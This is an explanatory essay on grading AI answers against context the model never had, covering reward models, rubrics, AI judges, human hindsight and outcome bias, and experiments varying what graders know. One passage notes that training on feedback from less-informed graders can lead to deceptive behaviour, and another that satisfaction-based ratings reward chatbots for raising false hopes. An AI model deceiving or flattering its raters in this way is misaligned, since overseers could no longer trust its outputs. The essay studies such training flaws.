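# Grading AI outputs against context the model was never given

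## What does it mean to grade an answer on information the model lacked?

Developers constantly grade the answers of large language models. The grader, which may be a human rater, another AI model or a set of automatic tests, gives an answer a score or picks it over another answer. Developers can then use the grades to train the model, making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, or to rank it against other models.

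Sometimes the grader has information that the model never had. A rater knows why the user wanted the answer, or a test requires a function name that nobody mentioned, and an answer that was sensible given the request gets a bad mark. The mark may be accurate, because the answer did fail, but it is less clear that anyone should use it to train or rank a model.

### How answers get their grades

A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text. Developers then refine it in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answers that score higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, distinguishes two prominent kinds of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer. Reinforcement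 learning with verifiable rewards is used for tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result.

In the human version, the rewards come from comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this. Crowdworkers wrote a message asking the model for help with a task, saw two possible answers, and chose the more helpful and honest one. People cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, so the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the choices. It reads a request and an answer and outputs a score. Under the usual assumption, if answer A scores d points higher than answer B, the chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−d), so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead means about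 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly.

The crowdworkers' choices also produced Elo ratings, like those used in chess, that ranked the models. Companies still pay people for such judgments. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes how the company trained and tested the model, lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs.

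An AI judge, a language model instructed to score or compare other models' answers, can replace the rater. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a method in which the judge uses a "constitution", a set of principles that people wrote beforehand.

For open-ended work, the judge often has a rubric, a list of criteria that someone may have written for a single task. For *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research requests. Each criterion has a weight between −5 and 5, and an AI judge gives the answer 1 for meeting it fully, 0.5 for meeting it partly and 0 for not meeting it. The score is the weighted total divided by the sum of the positive weights. If a rubric has just two criteria, with weights of 5 and 3, an answer that fully meets the first and partly meets the second gets 6.5 out of 8, or about 0.81.

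Sharma and colleagues built their rubrics to compare systems, but developers also use rubric scores as training rewards. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five AI judges in this kind of training, using medical and scientific questions, and found that changing only the judge substantially changed the quality of the resulting models.

### Hidden context

Suppose a user asks a model to suggest a dessert for a dinner party and says nothing more. One in five such parties includes a guest with a nut allergy. Almond cake is worth 1.0 if nobody has the allergy and 0 if somebody does. Fruit salad is worth 0.7 either way. The model suggests almond cake. The rater knows that this party has an allergic guest, so fails the answer.

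The allergy is hidden context, meaning information that affects the grade and that the model did not have when it answered. The term comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which uses it slightly differently, for information that affects people's feedback and that the reward model does not receive. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the users come from well-off families and prefer other content. Because the reward model does not receive users' incomes, training produces a chatbot that mentions the grant less, which hurts the students who need it.

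The two senses usually coincide because the reward model sees the same request as the answering model. They differ when developers give the reward model or AI judge notes about the user but withhold them from the answering model. The notes are then not hidden in Siththaranjan and colleagues' sense, because the reward model or judge can see them, but the answering model still has to choose a dessert without them.

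A grader can also know less than the model, for example when a person rates an AI agent's work without seeing everything the agent saw and did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that training on such feedback can lead to deceptive behaviour.

### How the grader comes to know more

The rater is often the person who wrote the request, as at Anthropic in 2022, where Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. This has the advantage that the writer of a request is well placed to judge whether an answer serves its purpose. But she may also judge it on information she never gave the model. Someone asking about a dinner, for example, may know that it is for her allergic brother and not notice that she left him out of the message. If she records only which answer she preferred, nobody can tell afterwards whether his allergy affected her choice.

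Other graders get the extra information from a document. Some have a reference answer, which is only one acceptable answer, and may treat its accidental features as requirements. Others have a rubric. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways rubrics go wrong, based on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. One is that a rubric "assumes a context not in the prompt", such as a jurisdiction, audience, tool or constraint, and answers are scored against it. A rubric based on Californian law would have this fault if the user had asked for a tenancy agreement without naming a place. Automatic tests for code have it when they call a function by a name that the task never gave.

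In other cases the grader has more information because it grades later. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model to forecast real events from information available beforehand, and rewarded it once the events had resolved. The grader has a fact the forecaster could not have had, but the grading is sound because the model answers with a probability and the reward is a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports its probabilities truthfully. A good 80% forecast scores poorly when the event doesn't happen, but forecasting this way still gives a better average score over many questions. Training improved the model's Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecast and outcome, by 27%.

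*RLHS* (2025) takes a similar approach to chatbots that advise customers. Before giving feedback, raters see a simulation of what came of the advice, such as whether the item the customer bought met their needs. The concern is that rating chatbots on immediate satisfaction rewards them for raising false hopes. A design can therefore give graders knowledge of the outcome on purpose. This causes trouble when graders judge a single decision by its outcome alone, which is an easy mistake because of hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more predictable once one knows that it happened.

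Sometimes the missing information does not exist, and a rater fills the gap in a vague request with an assumption, then grades as if the user had stated it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of answers on which human raters disagreed. Underspecified tasks, which leave out information needed to tell which of several answers is best, contributed to 20% of the disagreements in one dataset and 22% in another. In one example, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, which is a kind of database program. One answer spoke as the server and described how robust and scalable it was, while the other printed a mock command prompt. Both readings are valid, so a rater who marks either answer down for its reading is grading against a preference the user never expressed.

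*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits judging answers to a vague request into two steps: selecting a context, then judging the answers within it. A rater who imagines a constraint has selected a context without noticing.

Researchers rank models using datasets full of requests like these. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) asked three AI models which of 3,580 requests from five such datasets needed more context. All three flagged the same 1,881, a little over half. That count is probably too high. When the researchers had an AI model sort the requests by type, only about 18% lacked information essential to an answer, while 76% were open-ended, which is a much less serious problem.

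### Case facts and standing rules

Some hidden context is a standing rule, meaning that it stays the same from task to task. For example, raters might always mark down answers that run over a page, or an AI judge might apply the same constitution to everything. The rule may be bad, but the model can learn it from thousands of grades without being given a copy.

A case fact holds for only one task, such as the guest's allergy or the function name that a particular test expects. The model can't learn a new task's case facts from earlier grades, but it can learn how often such facts turn up. A model that is marked down for enough almond cakes may learn that dinner guests sometimes have allergies, which is useful, but it still won't know whether tonight's guest has one.

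The same rubric can contain both. Sharma and colleagues give one example in which an explanation of a medical treatment should mention side effects or costs. That demand could appear in a rubric for a single request, but it would apply equally well to other questions about treatments, and a model could learn it from them.

### When is the demand fair?

A grade can be fair even if it depends on context the model was never given. People leave a great deal unsaid because a competent reader will supply it. The grade's fairness depends on whether the model could have inferred the missing information from the request, learned it from earlier grades, or asked for it.

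Rubric writers already expect models to infer some requirements. Sharma and colleagues have a category for implicit requirements, which are points that a well-informed person would expect even though the user did not ask for them, and it includes side effects. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday and professional research tasks with 4,014 criteria, labels each criterion as an explicit request or an implicit but reasonable requirement. Aich and colleagues allow a strict demand if a reader could reasonably infer it from the prompt. All three draw the line in about the same place, and for all three the hard part is deciding what counts as reasonable.

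The best system that Sharma and colleagues tested met under 68% of the rubric on average, and they name missed implicit context as one of the two main reasons. Some of those misses are surely the systems' fault, but others may reflect what a particular expert happened to think of. A second and a third expert reviewed every rubric, which should have removed the oddest demands, and most of the implicit requirements that the systems missed were optional. Still, the score does not separate an obvious omission from a failure to guess what the expert had in mind.

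An AI reviewer is only of limited help with this sorting. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged good rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to name the fault in each. It caught every rubric that graded the wrong objective or rested on incorrect assumptions, but only a third of the rubrics it put in this class belonged there.

A model can learn standing rules from earlier grades, but not the facts of a new case. Learning the rules takes time, and the model loses marks until it does. A model that takes a benchmark once, with no training on the results, can't learn them this way. The same unstated rule can therefore be tolerable in a training reward but unfair in a ranking.

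The natural way for a model to learn a case fact is to ask the user. Malaviya and colleagues write the missing context as follow-up questions with answers. They might ask someone who wants to know whether coffee is good for them if they have hypertension, or someone making a first pumpkin pie if they have any dietary restrictions. But many settings don't let the model ask. The requests in *ResearchRubrics* are single-turn, so the user sends one message and the system returns one report, with no chance for the user to reply. Where a model can ask, it may lose marks for doing so. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which AI judges unduly penalized a system for asking the user to clarify an underspecified request.

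If none of these routes is open, the model can meet the demand only by luck or by playing safe every time.

### Two standards for one cake

The request for a dessert gave no hint of an allergy, and the model could have learned from earlier grades only that some people have allergies. It could have asked if the setting allowed questions, but suppose it didn't. The rater can judge the almond cake by how the answer turned out. By that standard it failed, because a guest could not eat the cake and fruit salad would have been better.

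Or she can judge how good a choice it was given only the information the model had, which means setting aside her knowledge that a guest at this party has an allergy. She still has to consider the chance of an allergy, because she is judging how each dessert would do across all the parties that could have led to the same request, with and without an allergic guest. The suggestion of a cake might have been right even if the cake failed tonight, or reckless even if everyone enjoyed it.

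## Can people who know more judge as if they did not?

Almond cake was the better suggestion given the information the model had. Four parties in five have no allergic guest, so the cake is worth 0.8 on average, compared with 0.7 for fruit salad. The cake is the better choice if the chance of an allergy is below 30%.

A rater who knows about tonight's guest could misjudge the suggestion in several ways. Hindsight bias may make her feel that the allergy was likely all along and that the model should have allowed for it. Or she may accept that the chance was only one in five and still think worse of the suggestion because it turned out badly, which is outcome bias. She may also struggle to see the request as it looked to someone who had only the request, which is the curse of knowledge. The three often occur together but need different remedies. For example, giving the rater the correct odds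 corrects hindsight bias but may not reduce outcome bias.

### Hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge

The classic experiments date from 1975 and are described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the event had ended. Each of these groups got a different ending, so three of the four were false.

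The English-speaking students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The ending raised the estimate in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. A shift of that size would change the verdict on the cake by raising the estimated chance of an allergy from 20% to about 31%.

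The endings also changed which facts seemed important. According to one line in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students without an ending gave this line 4.3, and students who read of a British victory gave it 5.8. A rater could make the same mistake with a dessert request if she pointed to the words "dinner party" as the clue the model missed, without noticing that she saw them as a clue only after learning about the allergy.

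Fischhoff had not asked these students to disregard the ending, but in a second experiment he told 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. Knowing the ending still raised their estimates by 9.2 points, compared with 10.8 in the first experiment, a difference small enough to be chance. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who had not.

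The third task is closest to a rater's, because a rater has to work out how things looked to somebody with less information. In 1989 the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber studied this problem, which they called "the curse of knowledge". In their experiments, better-informed people could not ignore their private information even when doing so was in their interest. Trading in a market reduced the effect by about half.

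Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. One, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of d = 0.60. (Cohen's d is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed to replicate the result. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that the 2021 team also repeated a related experiment from 1977, this time with 608 people, and found d = 0.40. Hindsight bias is probably real, but less dependable than Fischhoff's 24 out of 24 suggests.

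### Outcome bias

Outcomes also sway people who know exactly what the odds were. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by stating the odds in every case. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain can have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

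This first experiment had only 20 students, and each rated both versions. Many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which would have made the effect look smaller than it was. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated successes higher. Of the eight students, the four who believed they had ignored the outcome were all mistaken.

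The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than the text said, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. A man can have $200 for certain or take an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. This last result matters for raters who choose between two answers, because they can always see how the alternative would have done.

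Another experiment paired the better decision with the worse outcome. Students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for them both, and that each red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red and the other was a mystery. In one condition the classmate drew from the mystery deck first, then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card than after a red one, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck is short of reds. So a classmate who lost had decided better than one who won. But when the classmate won, 13 students became more willing to let her choose for them again and one became less willing. When she lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

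A developer who picks a model because of its grades is trusting it with future work. If the grades depend on luck, so does the choice, at least when there are only a few grades.

Later replications with far more people found the same bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. On average, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient made the decision himself, d was 0.77. These effects may be larger than the original ones because nobody could repeat an earlier rating, or because the study used just one scenario and it was an especially powerful one.

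Most of the students Baron and Hershey questioned in the original study thought that outcomes should not count, whereas participants in Aiyer and colleagues' replication mostly thought that they should, with averages above 4 on a five-point scale. Only 44 people in the replication disagreed. They also rated successes higher (d = 0.64), but with so few people the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.21 and 1.08.

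Most people in the replication, then, thought that using the outcome was the right way to judge a decision. Some may have said so to defend a rating they had just given, since the question came afterwards. Even so, a company that wants raters to judge answers on the information available to the model can't assume that they already share this standard. It would have to explain the standard, and the results for the 44 suggest that raters who accept it will still depart from it.

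Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, found outcome bias again in a survey of 2,058 Americans. In their version the successful operation was the riskier one, so people were giving the better rating to the worse bet. The bias reappeared when the same people answered again about four weeks later. That is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because everyone saw the same version both times and may have remembered it. (The researchers' AI simulations of these people approved of the decision whichever way it ended.)

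### Doctors grading doctors

Experiments on medical supervision are closer to trained people grading work for a living than experiments in which students judge an imaginary surgeon. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in the Netherlands scored fictional trainees' diagnostic work in six cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. In one case, a patient is short of breath, and the trainee assumes pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without considering a blood clot in the lung. Every supervisor read the same text until the last paragraph, in which the patient either recovered or turned out to have the clot. Each supervisor saw three good endings and three bad ones.

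The scale ran from 1 to 10, and 6 is the lowest passing grade in the Netherlands. The trainees averaged 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not, so the same work passed or failed depending on an outcome the trainee could not have known.

In both versions, the trainees had failed to consider or test for the other diagnosis, so 5.25 may even be the fairer grade. But a supervisor who gives that grade only after a bad outcome lets the same oversight pass when the patient is lucky.

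The supervisors also wrote comments, which van Sassen and colleagues broke down into separate points. After a bad ending, supervisors made 31% more negative points (2.35 per case against 1.80), while the number of positive points hardly changed. About 97% of all points, positive and negative, concerned the trainee's process rather than the result, and that share was slightly higher after a bad ending. Someone reading the comments would have seen specific, sensible remarks about the trainee's reasoning, and could not have told that the ending had affected how many there were. If AI raters behave the same way, auditing their written reasons will not reveal that the outcome influenced them.

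After commenting, the supervisors scored each trainee again without referring back to the first score. The average scores did not change, so thinking a case over did not correct the scores by itself. Nobody had warned the supervisors about outcome bias or asked them to disregard the ending.

None of this tells us whether the bad endings lowered the scores or the good endings raised them, because every supervisor knew how every case ended. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, added the missing comparison. They gave four cases to 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, and varied at random whether a case had a good ending, a bad one or none. The cases ranged from excellent to poor care. For three of them the ending made a large difference to how many doctors called the care adequate:

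| Case and quality of care | Bad ending | No ending | Good ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5% | 8% | 24% |

When care was good, nearly all of the effect came from doctors marking it down after a bad outcome. The effect for poor care came mostly from doctors excusing it because the patient had done well. Extra knowledge can therefore inflate a grade as well as lower it. For example, a rater who knows that everyone at the dinner loves almonds may overrate a careless suggestion of almond cake.

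In the fourth case, a patient with a headache received excellent care, and doctors rated that care about equally well whatever the outcome. They put the chance of a bad outcome at between 7% and 8% in all three groups. An earlier American study using the same case also found no effect. Plaum and colleagues suggest that outcome bias may be weaker when care is excellent, and also that every doctor recognized the bad outcome here as rare. One such case is not enough to show which explanation is right. If outcome bias is weaker for excellent work, raters will judge outstanding AI answers fairly and mostly misjudge answers that are merely reasonable.

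The doctors had been practising for almost 14 years on average, and the more experienced ones were just as susceptible.

### Does it help to ask people to ignore what they know?

Asking people to ignore what they know does not seem to do much. Fischhoff's instruction reduced the effect from 10.8 points to 9.2, and van Sassen and colleagues write that cautioning reviewers about outcomes has proved ineffective. In one experiment, however, people managed to ignore what they knew almost perfectly.

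Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, gave 90 participants, recruited from psychology courses, scenarios with two possible outcomes. In one, researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical, and the hurricane either strengthens or weakens. Participants who did not know the actual outcome gave it a 50% chance on average. Others saw the outcome on the page and were told to answer as if they did not know it. They gave it 59%. This part of the study repeats Fischhoff's second experiment and found almost the same gap.

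The second group then turned to a new page that showed the same scenario without the outcome, with instructions to reread it and try not to use anything they had learned on the previous page. Their average fell to 49%, almost the same as the average for people who had never known the outcome.

People were told to ignore the outcome both times, so that instruction alone can't explain the change. Salmen and colleagues think the change comes from what people believe the experimenter wants. When she shows them the outcome, they assume it must matter, even if she also asks them to ignore it. When the outcome is no longer shown and she asks again, they conclude that an answer without it is now appropriate.

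This is encouraging, but participants had read about hindsight bias at the start and then answered the same question twice in a row, so they could probably guess which way their second answer was supposed to move. With two possible outcomes, people also say 50% when they have no idea, so an average of 49% doesn't prove that each participant recovered the view they would have held without knowing the outcome.

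The improvement was also fragile. Two weeks later, 64 of the participants judged the scenarios again, with no outcomes on the page. They gave the actual outcome 54% in scenarios they had last judged without it in view, and 63% in scenarios they had last judged with it in view. Taking the outcome off the page worked within minutes, but it did not undo a judgment that people had made with the outcome in view two weeks earlier.

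People set the outcome aside successfully here, while Baron and Hershey's students could not, even though they believed they should. This is partly because the two experiments measure different things. Salmen and colleagues asked for a probability. Baron and Hershey supplied the probability and asked how good the decision was, so their students would have shown the bias even if they understood the odds perfectly. Similarly, a rater could go back to the request alone, correctly put the chance of an allergy at 20%, and still think almond cake was a poor suggestion because she is picturing the guest who couldn't eat it.

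The students also never got a second attempt at the rating. They rated a decision knowing its outcome and gave their opinion about outcomes later. Agreeing with a principle afterward is much easier than redoing a judgment without the information. Salmen and colleagues' experiment does not show whether people would rate decisions more fairly if they redid their judgments this way.

Sezer and others, as described by Aiyer and colleagues, found that outcome bias shrank when people considered a decision-maker's intentions before evaluating the decision. When a decision turns out badly, Baron and Hershey likewise suggest reviewing it from the decision-maker's point of view. For an AI answer, this could mean writing down what the request did and did not say, and which readings were plausible, before giving a score. Researchers differ on how well debiasing works in general. Salmen and colleagues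 describe hindsight bias as having resisted various attempts to remove it, whereas Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, write that debiasing strategies have been effective in various areas.

It is more reliable to keep the information from the judge, as Plaum and colleagues did with their no-ending group. Van Sassen and colleagues object that this is neither feasible nor desirable for medical supervisors, because knowing the outcome leads to more specific comments on process and so to better teaching. Their own results give that reason little support, since knowing the ending made no significant difference to how specific the comments were and raised the share about process only from 96% to 98%. They also suggest keeping the numerical score separate from the written feedback, which seems more useful because the trainee can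 then learn from the outcome without it determining whether she passes.

### When the outcome is evidence

People are sometimes right to take outcomes into account. If a bridge falls down, it is reasonable to suspect the engineer before seeing the drawings. Baron and Hershey explain when this kind of inference is sound.

When the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, a bad result is some evidence that those things pointed towards a different choice. Suppose an AI agent read hundreds of files before changing a program, and the rater has opened none of them. If the program breaks, she may fairly suspect that one of the files contained a warning. She has much less reason for this kind of suspicion when the AI is answering a one-line request for a dessert, because she can read the whole request herself.

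A judge can also learn about the odds from an outcome. Fischhoff imagines someone who has seen four wars exactly like the one in Nepal, two of which the Gurkhas won. When she hears that they won the fifth, she should raise her estimate for the next such war, from 50% to 60% on a simple count. Similarly, a rater who has no idea how common nut allergies are learns something when a guest turns out to have one. But a single case should barely change the estimate of a rater who has seen hundreds, and it should not change it at all if she already knows that the rate is one in five.

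This defence applies to the students in Fischhoff's first experiment, who could reasonably learn something about colonial wars from how one such war ended. It does not apply to those in his second, who were asked what they would have thought without knowing the ending, or to people judging a bet on a fair roulette wheel.

The doctors are a less clear-cut case. Plaum and colleagues did not tell them the odds, so a bad ending could reasonably have raised their estimate of the risk a little. But in the abdominal pain case, the estimate was 15% among doctors who saw no ending and 32% among those who saw a bad one. That difference is large for one patient to justify, given the doctors' 14 years in practice. In van Sassen and colleagues' experiment, the trainee had not considered the alternative diagnosis, so a patient's recovery was no evidence that the trainee had found a good reason to rule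 it out.

### From medical trainees to AI answers

No one in these experiments was rating AI answers, so applying the results to people who do takes some guesswork. The supervisors are the nearest match because, like many people who rate AI answers, they had relevant training, gave a numerical score, explained it in writing, and knew something that the person they were scoring did not.

The doctors learned what happened afterwards, while a rater usually knows a fact that was already true when the model answered. The guest, for example, had her allergy before anyone asked about dessert. This difference may not matter much. Fischhoff mentions five other experiments in which people's estimates depended on whether they knew how an uncertain event had turned out, not on whether it lay in the past or the future.

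A missed blood clot is also more upsetting than an uneaten cake, and van Sassen and colleagues cite research in which reviewers judged care more harshly when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary. This is a reason to expect a smaller effect for everyday requests, although the gambles show that even a bet of a few hundred imaginary dollars can produce one.

AI raters are probably worse off than Baron and Hershey's participants in another respect. The participants were given the odds. A rater looking at a dessert request isn't, so she has to estimate the chance of an allergy while knowing that there is one. Hindsight bias can then distort her estimate, and outcome bias can also distort her judgment of the answer.

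The effect is harder to predict when raters choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. Knowing about the allergy may not change the choice if both answers suggest something with nuts, since both look worse, but it could easily decide the choice between almond cake and fruit salad. Even if knowing a hidden fact shifts scores by one point on a ten-point scale, the number of choices it reverses depends on how often it favours one answer and how close the two answers were to begin with.

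Raters who wrote the request themselves would perhaps find it hardest to judge fairly. A company can keep a note about the user off a rater's screen, but it can't make the woman whose brother has the allergy forget about it. She has known about it for years, and Salmen and colleagues' participants had trouble after two weeks.

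## What happens when only the grader is shown the extra information?

Researchers can test how hidden context affects grades by having the same models answer the same requests and changing only what the graders know. Malaviya and colleagues did this with human and AI judges, using their follow-up questions and answers as the missing context.

### Three ways to compare the same models

Each of the 1,881 requests that needed more context got about nine follow-up questions. For a user who wanted a five-day itinerary in Switzerland starting from Basel, the questions covered budget, favourite activities and travelling companions. Each question came with possible answers, such as "economy", "mid-range" and "luxury" for budget. OpenAI's GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that all the answers could be true of the same traveller. The context was therefore invented, but people who checked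 a sample of the questions found about three-quarters of them important.

The researchers compared three pairs of models in three ways. In the first, neither the models nor the graders saw the traveller's details. In the second, only the graders saw them. In the third, both did. The models had the same information in the first two, so a difference between those results comes from what the graders knew.

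For each pair of models, people graded answers to 100 requests, with three people judging each one. Five AI judges graded the full set. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model won by majority vote, with the first-named model's share first. The rest were ties.

| Models compared | Graders | Nobody has the context | Only the graders have it | Everyone has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
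| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | AI judges | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | AI judges | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | AI judges | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |

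Giving the context to the AI judges alone changed the outcome for every pair. Gemini and Gemma lost their leads, and Claude went from level with Llama to ten points behind. The human graders, however, preferred the same model in the first two versions for every pair. Claude's share of human votes fell from 59% to 46%, but each human figure is based on fewer than 100 requests, so the drop could be due to chance.

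The results changed again when the models got the context too. Claude, which had narrowly lost to Llama when only the AI judges had the context, now won 75% to 24%. The winner changed in two of the three pairs, both in the AI judges' verdicts and in people's votes, though not in the same two pairs. A developer choosing a model for users who explain what they need could easily pick the wrong one from results where only the graders had the context.

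When only the grader sees the extra information, an answer can win by luck. Suppose two models each suggest a dessert for a guest, and only the grader knows that the guest is allergic to almonds. Fruit salad beats almond cake, even though the model that suggested it didn't know about the allergy. If both models know, neither suggests almonds, and the grader picks the better dessert.

The mismatched ranking is still meaningful, because luck should average out over many requests and a model whose answers to bare requests suit more users should win. But the average is fair only if each kind of user appears about as often as in real life. In the first-time pumpkin pie example, the possible answers about diet were none, gluten-free, dairy-free, vegan and low-sugar. If GPT-4o picked each of these equally often, four in five cooks would have a dietary restriction. A model that sensibly assumed no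 restriction and gave an ordinary recipe would then lose most of the time.

Malaviya and colleagues designed the mismatched version partly to find out which users models' answers suit by default. In a separate test, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's answers to requests without context would suit different people. Gemini rated the answers as best suited to Western users, people with middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Human ratings of a smaller sample correlated moderately with Gemini's for age (0.65) and culture (0.53), but only weakly for economic situation (0.28). If the pattern is real, hiding context from a model lowers its grades most when the user is unlike the people its default answers suit.

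The researchers had also told the AI judges to check each answer against every stated preference and choose the answer that met more of them. Human graders had to go through the same list before choosing. The results therefore show what happens when graders apply hidden context as a checklist. A grader who knows about an allergy but hasn't been told to check for it might penalize an answer less for ignoring it, or not at all.

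The checklist probably also explains why the AI judges' rate of ties fell from 6–8% to under 1%. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that explicit checks lead judges to give more weight to small differences between answers.

Because the graders chose between two answers, the results don't show how many marks a reasonable answer loses. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may make different assumptions when a request is vague.

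### Why agreement between graders is not reassuring

A company that checks its graders by how often they agree might see the mismatched grading as an improvement. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of graders who sided with the majority, so a two-to-one split counts as 67%. When only the AI judges got the context, their agreement about Claude and Llama rose from 64% to 75%. For the other two pairs it rose from 68% to 78% and from 73% to 81%, which was higher than when the models also had the context. Agreement among people rose by three to five points, but increases that small could be chance.

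This is to be expected, because a list of preferences gives all the graders the same standard, whether or not the model could have known about the preferences. If ten raters all know about the nut allergy, all ten may fail the almond cake, but their agreement doesn't show whether the model could have found out about the allergy.

The graders' written reasons also looked better, much as the Dutch medical supervisors' comments stayed sensible after a bad outcome. Graders who saw the context wrote less about style, length and other surface features (by five to seven percentage points) and more about relevance and completeness.

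### When a correct answer misleads the judge

Many AI judges get a reference answer instead of facts about the user. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that even a correct reference can make a judge much worse. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find errors in 310 news summaries in which human annotators had already marked the faulty sentences. They varied only what else the judge saw: nothing, the original article, a correct summary written by a person, or both.

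| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |
| A reference summary only | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flags and the share of correct sentences that it leaves alone. A judge that guesses scores 0.5.

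A model writing a summary sees the article but not the reference, so a judge shown only the article has the same information as the model. That judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences. When the judge was also shown the reference, it wrongly flagged 70%, even though it could still check them against the article. The result held in two more runs.

The likely reason is that an article has many good summaries. Suppose an article contains eight facts worth reporting, and a summary has room for four. If the model and the person who wrote the reference each choose four at random, on average only two of the model's facts will also be in the reference. The other two are true, but a judge won't find them there. In general, with n facts and room for k, an average share of 1 − k/n of the model's accurate sentences will seem to lack support. For a four-fact summary, that share is three-quarters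 if the article has 16 facts and zero if it has four. Real writers often pick the same main points, so the true share should be lower, but it still grows with the number of acceptable summaries.

This doesn't explain why the judge relied so heavily on the reference when it also had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one for the relevant passage. They present this as an interpretation, since they measured only the judge's verdicts.

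When a question has only one right answer, the reference covers every correct answer. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge 500 pairs of correct and false answers to such questions. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no supporting material, 0.852 with background knowledge about the question, and 0.919 with the reference answer instead. Some of that advantage arises because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to approve. But the judge also caught slightly more of the false answers, 88% compared with 85%.

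Most requests fall somewhere between a factual question and a news summary. A reference answer of "fruit salad" could make lemon sorbet look wrong, even though sorbet would also suit the guest with the nut allergy. How much a reference misleads a judge should therefore depend on how many good answers it leaves out and on whether the judge treats it as one example or as the standard.

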